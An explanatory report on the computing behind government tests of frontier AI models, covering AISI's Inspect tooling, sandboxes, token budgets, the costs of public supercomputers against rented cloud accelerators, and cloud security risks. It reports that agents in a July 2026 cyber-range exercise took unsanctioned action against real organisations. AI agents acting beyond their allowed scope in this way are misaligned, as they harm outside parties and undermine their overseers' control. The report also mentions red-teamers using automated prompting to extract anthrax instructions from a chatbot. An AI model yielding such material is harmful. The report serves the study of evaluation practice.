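# Computing for government tests of frontier AI models: public supercomputers and commercial cloud

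## What do government AI evaluators do, and whose computers do they use?

Public evaluators are government bodies that run their own tests of AI models, mainly frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into a company network unaided, and for weak safeguards, meaning refusals and filters that a determined user can get round. The UK announced the first such body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has CAISI, a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the EU, the work is done by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried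 in 2026 lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar institutes.

This testing usually needs several kinds of computers at once. A government can own some, rent others from a company such as Amazon, and rely on the firm that built the model for the rest.

### Why governments run tests themselves

The official case for government testing rests mainly on independence and secret knowledge. When the UK government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* in 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, later told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A state body has no product to sell, so its findings have a different kind of credibility.

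One argument is that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive information. Judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard for an attacker. AISI writes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how a model's answers could lead to actual harm often takes closely held information about threat actors. Some AISI staff come from the intelligence agencies.

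The second argument applies to fewer of the institute's tests than the first. The 2023 paper listed four areas for the institute to test: misuse of dual-use capabilities such as chemistry and hacking, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over a system. Classified knowledge matters a great deal for testing weapons and hacking capabilities, but much less for testing effects on society, where the government planned to build on existing work by universities and independent institutes.

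Unlike the AI Office, which has legal powers over developers, AISI is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and has no say over whether a company releases one.

Both arguments affect the choice of computers. An evaluator that can reach a model only through the developer's servers has to trust the developer to serve the right model and leave the test questions alone. If test questions contain sensitive knowledge, an evaluator must still send them to whatever machine runs the model.

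### Weights, tokens and accelerators

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training. Running the finished model is called inference. Software splits the input text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and then computes a reply one token at a time, using the weights again for each new token.

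The arithmetic is simple, but there is a huge amount of it, so it runs on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most accelerators are GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing graphics (Davies and Vipra, 2025, *Computing Commons*). The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so their weights have to be split across several accelerators. Public supercomputers ration their time in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one accelerator running for an hour.

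Whoever holds a model's weights can run, alter and copy the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. Outsiders use a closed-weight model by sending text to an online service and getting text back. White-box access also lets a researcher examine the weights or the model's internal activity as it runs.

### One test from start to finish

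Some of AISI's tests are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model a long task and let it act as an agent, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. In a third kind, experts try to break the model's safeguards. The New York Times reporter watched four of them use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until the chatbot produced instructions for making anthrax. AISI also runs studies that compare people who use a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

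Agent tests involve the most machinery. In July 2026, for example, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

A range gives the agent something to find or steal. The Last Ones, a range AISI has used since before that exercise, simulates an attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must take sensitive data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones. Each model gets five attempts, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The task files and the program that runs the test are on an ordinary computer that the evaluator controls. AISI runs its tests with *Inspect*, an open-source framework that other evaluators also use.

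Inspect sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns text, which may include a command to run. Of the 122 runs in July, 43 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are closed-weight models, so inference ran on servers belonging to the developer or to a cloud company that serves the model for it. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off for the exercise. These filters block hacking requests, and ordinary customers cannot remove them.

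The model's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, while the model itself runs outside it, where the weights are. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect, also outside the sandbox, passes each command in and returns the output to the model.

The sandbox can be a container, which walls off some processes on a shared machine, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and isolates more strongly. AISI used virtual machines in July, inside its own research environment. Containers and virtual machines don't normally need accelerators. A sample configuration in AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation gives the attacking container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, and the victim container one gigabyte. A realistic corporate network takes many more machines, but still ordinary ones.

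The sandbox's internet access is a separate setting. In July AISI had deliberately left it on so that agents could download tools, and in 10 of the 122 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. They did this through the internet access they had been given, and none of them broke out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems.

Scoring a cyber range takes almost no computing, since a program can check which milestones the agent reached. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so AISI has a second model grade them against a rubric that experts wrote, and it calibrates the grader against human scores. Grading these answers is therefore another inference job, possibly on another company's servers. This matters for secrecy because a rubric for a weapons question is close to being an answer key.

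By default, Inspect saves the transcripts of a test as logs in a folder on the machine that runs it. After the July alarm, AISI's staff reviewed the full set of runs with automated scanning and expert reading. When a model is closed-weight, every message to and from it also passes through the developer's servers, so AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

### Three different computing jobs

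The example above mostly involves **querying a closed-weight model**, so the evaluator needs no accelerators of its own to run the model. It needs a modest computer, a sandbox if the model will act as an agent, a connection to the developer's service, and a way to pay for tokens. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which AISI published in June 2026, describes software that sits between its researchers and the companies whose models they call, keeping an audit trail and holding down costs. The evaluator must also have permission to use the model. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement.

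**Running an open-weight model oneself** requires enough accelerators to hold the weights, serving software (commonly vLLM), and work to keep the system running throughout the test. In exchange, the questions stay on machines the evaluator has chosen, and nobody can change the model between runs. AISI's playbook includes a layer for this work, with supercomputer-scale inference for the largest open-weight models. Evaluators without accelerators can pay a firm to host an open model, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, both of which are on AISI's list of *Model Providers* for Inspect, but the questions then go to an outside company.

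**White-box research and retraining** are the most demanding kinds of work. To study a model's internal activity, a researcher needs software that works directly on the weights as the model runs. Inspect's options for local models include two such tools, TransformerLens and nnterp. Retraining, or fine-tuning, changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples. An evaluator might do this to find out how much more the model can do without its safeguards. Retraining generally takes more memory than inference with the same model, because the training software must keep track of how to adjust each weight it changes.

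Closed-weight models complicate this third job. AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to fine-tune it through the developer's service. AISI can then retrain the model without direct access to its weights or to the computers that do the training. Such services don't ordinarily show the model's internal activity, so AISI needs further access from the developer to study it. AISI acknowledges that retraining can produce a model more dangerous than the original, and says such models need protection that matches the danger, wherever they are kept.

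### Where the work can run

There are three main places for all this:

- A **public supercomputer** is a large machine that public money pays for and that many research groups share. The UK's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs. Users apply for time on it through the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded pool of AI computing. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* gives the range of awards: up to 10,000 GPU hours for a first project, and up to a million for the largest national ones.
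- A **commercial cloud** is computing that a private company owns, runs and rents out. AISI's internal research and development platform is built on Amazon's cloud, AWS, as AISI mentions in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.
- The **developer's machines** are the servers on which an AI company runs its own models. Evaluators mostly reach them over the internet. In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the developer's premises or systems.

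Who pays for computing is a separate question from who operates the machines. Davies and Vipra use "public compute" for any scheme in which government funds give particular groups access to computing, including vouchers for private cloud services. That definition is sensible for industrial policy, but it would be misleading when judging the security of a test, because a researcher who spends a government voucher at Amazon is still working on Amazon's computers.

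The distinction between the cloud and the developer's machines is also unclear. Inspect can reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Anthropic's models through those two and Google's. Anthropic provides its newer tool for controlling a computer screen on its own service and on Google's cloud, but the same models use an older tool on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. A test that depends on that tool could plausibly give different results on different services.

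So evaluators rarely make a single choice between a supercomputer and the cloud. In the July exercise, the sandboxes ran in AISI's research environment, quite likely on the Amazon-based platform, while the models ran on the developers' side. AISI could have added a large open-weight model for comparison by running it on Isambard-AI and sending the model's commands to the same kind of sandbox. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* list also includes sandbox software it maintains for Amazon's virtual machines and for Kubernetes, which manages containers on both public and private hardware.

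Evaluators can run a whole test inside one sealed facility if they use an open-weight model and run both it and the grader locally. Inspect can work with sandbox images loaded in advance onto a machine with no outside connection. With a closed-weight model, this is possible only if the developer hands over the weights or lets the evaluators into its own facility.

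## How much computing does it take to test a frontier model, and what does it cost?

The evaluator sets most of the cost in advance by choosing a token budget, the number of tokens a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. Agents use up tokens quickly because they reread all their earlier commands and output, which may run to 100,000 tokens, before each new command. In AISI's experiments, a summary replaces the older entries once the history passes 130,000 tokens, but at that length a budget of 100 million tokens still allows only about 770 steps.

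### What a small budget hides

The main evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's summer 2026 post *More compute, more capability* and the paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. AISI ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another.

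An evaluator can work out the result at every smaller budget from one long run, because the log records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at 50 million tokens each. Five fail, and the others succeed after 1, 3, 8, 20 and 45 million tokens. The same model then has a success rate of 10% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 50% at 50 million. If the evaluator had stopped every attempt at 2 million, nine would have been recorded as failures, including four that would have succeeded with a larger budget.

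AISI's results depended heavily on the kind of task. For the five benchmarks outside hacking, it measured the gain over the largest budget that other evaluators commonly use:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per attempt | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs on a command line) | 86 | 10 million | +1.3 points over 7.3 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 30 million | +0.3 points over 16 million |
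| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | +11.7 points over 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | +11.9 points over 64,000 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | +0.3 points over 16,000 |
| Cyber CTFs (self-contained hacking puzzles) | 71 | 50 million | all ten models still improving at the cap |
| The Last Ones (simulated corporate network) | 1 | 100 million | three of five models still improving at the cap |

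The two software benchmarks show little or no gain here partly because some evaluators already give them large token budgets. AISI's post instead starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on twelve tasks and varied by about 11 points between models.

Small token budgets mislead most in tests of hacking. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million. AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from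 roughly 2 hours to 14.

A low token budget also distorts comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year of releases, AISI's trend line for cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that tests every new model at the same small budget could underestimate both the latest model and the speed of progress. Readers often can't check published scores for this problem, because 42 of the 61 published sources AISI reviewed on how organisations ran the five non-cyber benchmarks gave no token budget.

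Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it did not. The cyber runs also used that kind of feedback, which seems realistic for hacking, where an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. It seems less realistic for advice on making a weapon, where feedback might take weeks in a laboratory. So an evaluator probably needs its largest token budgets for agents that work on computers, and can use much smaller ones for many question-and-answer tests.

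### How large should the budget be?

The time a task would take a skilled human is a rough guide to how many tokens an AI agent needs to solve it. AISI compared the two for 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a job AI agents can finish. For each task, it used the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long takes an agent roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

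AISI's rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week looks high. Even with an exponent of 1.0, 5 million tokens for an hour would become only 200 million for a 40-hour week. The Last Ones would take an expert around 20 hours, and its minimum of 30 million tokens is also far below a billion. In one case AISI mentions, a model did use up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. That was in MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs. AISI describes the power law as forthcoming work and says that the variation around it is large.

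The rule is less useful for choosing between tasks of similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with experts' difficulty ratings on 500 software tasks and found that the ratings predicted token use only weakly. I don't think this contradicts AISI, because only three of the 500 tasks would take a person more than four hours, and the paper counted all the tokens the agents used, while AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest.

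Spending per test can rise because models now finish bigger jobs, which would also cost more to have a person do, or because a model uses more computing on the same job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws this distinction. An evaluator has to pay in both cases, but learns more from the first case about what the model can do.

Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate rises by about the same absolute amount each time the token budget doubles. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes the same pattern and explains it through individual tasks, each of which tends to be solved within a fairly narrow range of token counts.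 Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore adds about the same gain as earlier doublings, but the second 50 million tokens cost as much as the first.

Beyond some point, using extra tokens for new attempts improves results more than extending a single attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured performance in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats a single rival attempt ten times out of eleven. Every system kept improving with longer runs, but the gains eventually fell below that rate. AISI's results are less favourable to restarts, since three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts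 than with one long one.

This leaves evaluators without a natural point at which to stop spending. METR (2026) argues that if a model's performance is still improving at high spending, a score at one fixed spending level isn't a satisfactory measure, and that it can help to report how much performance improves with the next increase in spending. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped completing new tasks, and is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

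### A first example: 100 billion tokens

If a closed-weight model gets ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the full test takes 1,000 attempts and at most 100 billion tokens.

The main part of AISI's study tested six models on five benchmarks, with two feedback settings and five attempts per task. The token limits for all attempts added up to about 329 billion, but the models used much less because most attempts ended early. On four of the five benchmarks, fewer than 8% of attempts ran out of tokens.

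The price depends mostly on cached input. When an agent sends the same history again, the developer's service can reuse earlier work, and the developer can charge less for those tokens. For example, a developer might charge $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. If 95% of the tokens are cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, a million tokens would cost about $0.93, and the full 100 billion about $92,500. Without the discount for cached input, the same test would cost $520,000.

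AISI's published spending is closer to the lower figure. In its March 2026 results, runs were limited to 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, always less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, and at that rate 100 billion tokens would cost less than $120,000. The models tested date from November 2025 or earlier, so testing a newer model could cost more if its price is higher.

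The actual cost would probably be well below the ceiling, because successful attempts stop early. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular, which limited its agents to 1,000 steps rather than limiting their tokens, paid under $1 a run for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. These figures cover only the model. Grading, sandboxes, and the salaries of the people who build the tasks and read the transcripts are extra.

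Evaluators can save money by ending a test once they have enough data. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test when the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The savings may be smaller for dangerous-capability tests, because their purpose can be to find a single rare success, and the tool is designed to collect more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

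All of this money buys computing on the developer's side, so a government with an idle supercomputer would still have to pay.

### A second example: one very large open-weight model

An evaluator testing an open-weight model can pay for accelerators instead of tokens, but first needs enough of them to hold the model in memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about 1 terabyte. Eleven accelerators with 96 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, with very little to spare.

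Running the model takes working memory as well. For each attempt in progress, the software stores intermediate results for the text the model has read so far, so longer histories and more simultaneous attempts need more memory. Sixteen accelerators would leave about 500 gigabytes for this. Running them for 30 days takes 11,520 accelerator-hours, more than the 10,000 that a first project on Isambard-AI can receive. Those 11,520 hours are about 0.02% of the 47.7 million that the machine could supply in a year.

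Those sixteen accelerators would have to handle about 38,600 tokens a second to get through the first example's 100 billion tokens in a month. With the same mix as before, only about 1,900 of those would need new computation, including some 390 tokens of output. Whether the accelerators could keep up depends on the model, the serving software and how many histories fit in the spare memory. If they couldn't, the work would take more accelerators or more days.

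### Renting and owning

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the hardware cost of the Isambard-AI supercomputer at over £200 million, including the data centre, power and cooling. Running costs, mostly electricity and then staff, bring the expected total to over £300 million across five to six years. If all 5,448 accelerators ran continuously for that time, £300 million would come to roughly £1.05 to £1.26 per accelerator-hour. At an assumed 70% use, the cost rises to £1.50 to £1.80 per hour used.

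Isambard-AI's chips combine an Nvidia H100 GPU with an ordinary processor, so the rental price of an H100 is a reasonable comparison. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour in actual deals with specialist cloud firms in mid-October 2026, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The largest clouds charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97, and its *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives Google's on-demand list price as $11.06.

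The table converts Isambard-AI's costs at an assumed exchange rate of four dollars to three pounds. Its last column shows how heavily an owned machine would have to be used to be cheaper than renting.

| Arrangement | Cost per accelerator-hour | Sixteen accelerators for 30 days | Owning is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI at full use | $1.40–1.68 | $16,100–19,400 | – |
| Isambard-AI at 70% use | $2.00–2.40 | $23,000–27,600 | – |
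| H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $31,600 | 51–61% use |
| H100, median advertised rate | $3.53 | $40,700 | 40–47% use |
| H100, Amazon prepaid block | $5.97 | $68,800 | 23–28% use |
| H100, Google on-demand list price | $11.06 | $127,400 | 13–15% use |

Owning accelerators is cheaper than renting them only if they are busy for most of the year. Suppose an evaluator needs sixteen accelerators for one month a year. At the prices paid in actual deals, renting them costs about $31,600. Owning sixteen at Isambard-AI's average cost would take $196,000 to $235,000 a year, mostly for idle hardware. If the evaluator needs them all year, renting costs about $384,000, much more than owning. On a shared national machine, the accelerators need not sit idle, because other researchers can use them when the evaluator doesn't.

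The comparison could be off in either direction. The Isambard team wrote "over £300M", so the true cost per hour is somewhat higher. But that money also pays for storage and support staff, which a cheap rental may not include, and the cheapest rental may also lack the fast connections needed when a model's weights are split across sixteen chips. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed Isambard-AI's type of chip from $2.29 in early September 2026. At that price, owning is cheaper only above 61–73% use, so an underused public machine could easily cost more than the cloud.

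Renters also risk price rises. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in October 2026 that rents had risen since January by 35% for H100s and 160% for the newer H200s. Sometimes chips are hard to get at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs at both the largest clouds and the specialist firms. An evaluator that has to test a model in the week before its release can't wait for prices to fall. An evaluator that owns its chips avoids these problems, but its chips become outdated as models grow.

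### Retraining and white-box research

A common method of retraining keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter: the weight, the direction in which to adjust it, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that steady the adjustments. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or at least 167 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each, not counting working memory. Running 167 accelerators for 30 days would use about 120,000 accelerator-hours and cost around $330,000 at $2.74 per accelerator-hour.

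Evaluators can often avoid most of this. A common method is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which reduces the memory needed to much closer to that of ordinary inference. A short retraining run may also take hours or days instead of a month. Evaluators who retrain a model through its developer's service pay the developer's price.

White-box research needs more storage. If a model has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, saving them all would take 840 kilobytes per token. A million tokens of transcript would then fill 840 gigabytes, nearly as much space as the trillion-parameter model itself. Researchers can save only the layers they care about, or analyse the numbers as the model runs and then discard them.

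## What are the security risks of running sensitive tests on a commercial cloud?

An evaluator that rents accelerators puts its files on another company's machines, alongside those of other customers. This is a risk mainly for the smaller set of material that the evaluator has good reason to keep secret, since much of its work uses public benchmarks.

### What an evaluator has to protect

| Material | What a leak would do | Can anyone repair the damage? |
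|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test questions | Models learn the answers, and scores stop measuring ability | Yes, by writing new questions |
| Weapons-related material | Attackers learn which steps experts think are hard, and perhaps how to get past them | No |
| Unreleased model weights | A thief can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards | No |
| Transcripts with dangerous answers | Attackers get finished instructions or working attack code | Partly: software makers can fix the flaws that the code exploits |
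| Findings about weak safeguards | Users learn how to get round a model's refusals | Partly: a developer can fix its own service, but can't recall downloaded weights |

Leaked questions make test scores misleading when models are trained on them. Developers train models on huge collections of text, and if that text includes a question and its answer, the model can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 30 of them. If 40 questions leak into its training data with their answers, the model may get all 40 right and still solve 18 of the other 60, raising its score to 58. The evaluator would think the model had become almost twice as capable. A developer that obtained the same 40 questions could instead train its model to refuse them. The score would then drop to 18, and a dangerous model would look safer than it is.

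An evaluator might never notice either problem, because a score that rises after a leak looks like progress. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in their files. A model that can complete the string has probably read the files, but this check only works if the string leaks with the questions.

The other leaks mostly harm people outside the evaluator. Even the questions from a good test of a model's weapons knowledge are useful to an attacker, because they point to the hard steps. Transcripts can be worse, since they also contain the model's answers. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so they can be stolen, and a thief who copies them has them permanently.

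How much sensitive material is exposed in the cloud depends on the test. When an evaluator queries a closed-weight model, the company serving the model receives every question anyway, so a leak of the questions from the evaluator's rented machines adds less exposure. But answer keys, grading rubrics, draft findings and logs covering several companies' models don't need to go to any developer, and a leak could expose all of them at once. If the evaluator runs an open-weight model on rented accelerators, the whole test is in the cloud.

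The risks below come in order of how strong the evidence is that they have harmed customers, starting with the strongest.

### Break-ins at the provider

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a short digital pass signed with a secret key. The service then checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make valid tokens for other people's accounts.

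In May and June 2023 a hacking group broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts. The group, which the board links to China, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. A second flaw let passes signed with that key open business accounts too, so the group could get into nearly any Exchange Online account in the world. It broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in the United States, the UK and elsewhere, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

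The attackers' passes were technically valid, so better passwords would not have stopped them. The State Department detected the intrusion with an alert it had written itself, based on a log of who opened which mailbox. On 16 June it told Microsoft, which had not noticed. That log came only with a more expensive licence, so a customer on an ordinary plan couldn't have set up the same alert. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months after the discovery it still didn't know.

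The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The intrusion is therefore weaker evidence against cloud providers in general than against Microsoft as it was in 2023. Joyce (2024), a board member, credits Microsoft in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts since then to improve its basic security.

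The case applies fairly directly to evaluators, even though the stolen emails had nothing to do with AI tests. Evaluators have to discuss weak safeguards with developers and ministers, and email is the obvious way to do it. This is also the best-documented case here, as there was an official inquiry and the victims included government departments.

The provider and the customer share responsibility for the usual defences. A provider should keep signing keys in special hardware and replace them often. The Cyber Safety Review Board also wants providers to supply security logs by default and at no extra charge. A customer can buy the fuller logs, check them, and encrypt its most sensitive files so that the provider can't read them.

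### Mistakes by the customer

Customers decide who can read each storage folder, which machines accept connections from the internet and what each program may do. One wrong setting can let an intruder in, even if the provider has made no mistake.

The best-known example is the 2019 theft of data from the American bank Capital One. An outsider got through a misconfigured firewall on the bank's Amazon-hosted systems and obtained the temporary credentials of a program behind it, which had permission to read far more of the bank's storage than it needed. The outsider used those credentials to copy the personal details of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

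Such mistakes are easy to make in AI testing. Automated software needs to read the questions, start the sandboxes and write the logs, and the quickest way to get it working is to give it broad permissions. Evaluators are also often in a hurry because a model's release is only days away.

The Capital One case is about as solid as the Microsoft one, and misconfiguration could well be the more common problem. The case comes second here because the victim was a bank and because it's hard to say how often misconfiguration happens. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, says in a brief on cloud security for AI that good public data on patterns of misconfiguration doesn't exist.

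The standard defence is to give each person and program as little access as possible, keep sensitive projects in separate accounts, and scan the settings continually for errors, as AISI has done on its own platform with the help of frontier models. Moving to another kind of computer wouldn't remove the risk because, as the Atlantic Council points out, a data centre's location doesn't affect whether its access controls are set correctly.

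### Losing the service

A provider can stop serving a customer, by choice or because its government requires it to. This doesn't expose secrets, but an evaluator could lose its tools, or its only copy of its records, in the week it has to test a new model.

The main case involves Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him on 6 February 2025. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, citing the Associated Press, reports that Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

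Microsoft disputes part of this story. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while the account was being disconnected, so that other services kept running. Both sides seem to agree that Khan lost his account, but they disagree about who disconnected it and whether that counts as withdrawing service.

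The case shows that one official at an international body can lose an account after sanctions. It doesn't show an American provider cutting off a whole institution, let alone an allied government's AI institute. A sudden dispute between allies might lead to such a cutoff, but for now that is a guess.

Cut-offs could also become a normal part of AI regulation. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies renting out large amounts of computing should help governments enforce AI rules, in some cases by restricting a customer's access. Their proposal is aimed at developers rather than evaluators. They also warn that such oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell to public bodies abroad.

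Evaluators can prepare by keeping copies of their tests and logs elsewhere and by using software that runs on several clouds, as Inspect largely does already. These steps help much less with a closed-weight model, because its developer decides where it is available.

### Other customers on the same machine

Cloud companies keep prices down by putting several customers on one physical machine and relying on software to keep them apart. Customers in containers share the core of the machine's operating system, so a program that exploits a flaw to escape its container may be able to read whatever else is on the machine.

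In July 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed a flaw of this kind in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to Nvidia GPUs. The Atlantic Council cites it as an example of how one flaw in popular software can affect customers of many cloud companies at once. The discovery shows that the separation between customers can fail, but not that an attacker has used this failure to steal from another customer.

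An evaluator can protect its tests by separating them more strongly from other customers' work. It can insist on virtual machines, or pay to have a physical machine to itself. A very large AI model would probably fill a whole machine anyway, so paying for one may add little to the cost.

The choice of provider may matter more. The Atlantic Council warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack the security operations of large, established providers, and that customers could put quick access ahead of security because chips are scarce. The cheapest H100 rentals come from these specialists. Some may be secure enough, but an evaluator would have to check this before counting the lower price as a saving.

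### Foreign legal demands

American law can give the US government access to data through the company that holds it, even if the data is stored in London or Paris. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, describes two main powers.

Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can require a provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored. They first need a warrant, which requires a judge to find reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains useful evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. The law covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, according to Richard, some non-American companies with American customers.

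Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies for intelligence purposes without a warrant, including data on servers abroad.

The CLOUD Act seems a fairly small threat to most test material, because something like a set of biology questions is unlikely to be evidence of a crime. Logs of an AI agent attacking a real company, as in AISI's July exercise, could be. For the rest, the US government seems more likely to use Section 702, because an intelligence service might well want to know what a foreign government has concluded about American AI models. CAISI doesn't have this problem because it is part of the US government.

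The most quoted evidence comes from a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, said he couldn't guarantee that data from the public body that buys for French schools and town halls would never go to the US government, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* notes that he was under oath.

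People often cite this as proof that Microsoft hands over European data. It only shows that the company can't rule it out, which follows from the law anyway. The better evidence on what providers have actually done is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a hearing in May 2026 at which French representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon also testified under oath:

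- Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, according to Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France. She said that the company had promised in its contracts to challenge every demand in court.
- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had never passed data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States to the US government. When the chairman asked whether that covered demands with a secrecy order attached, AWS's representative said it did.
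- Google's representative said that US law prevented the company from giving details of FISA demands. It publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise.

These denials are some evidence, since false testimony under oath has consequences. But they came from national managers, who may not know about secret demands to the parent company, and de Bilbao said she wasn't a specialist. Google's answer also suggests that an outsider couldn't check the others' claims about FISA. This risk ranks below the sharing of machines here because the only direct evidence on European public data indicates that none has been handed over. Ranking it higher would also be reasonable, because the power to demand data certainly exists and secrecy could hide its use.

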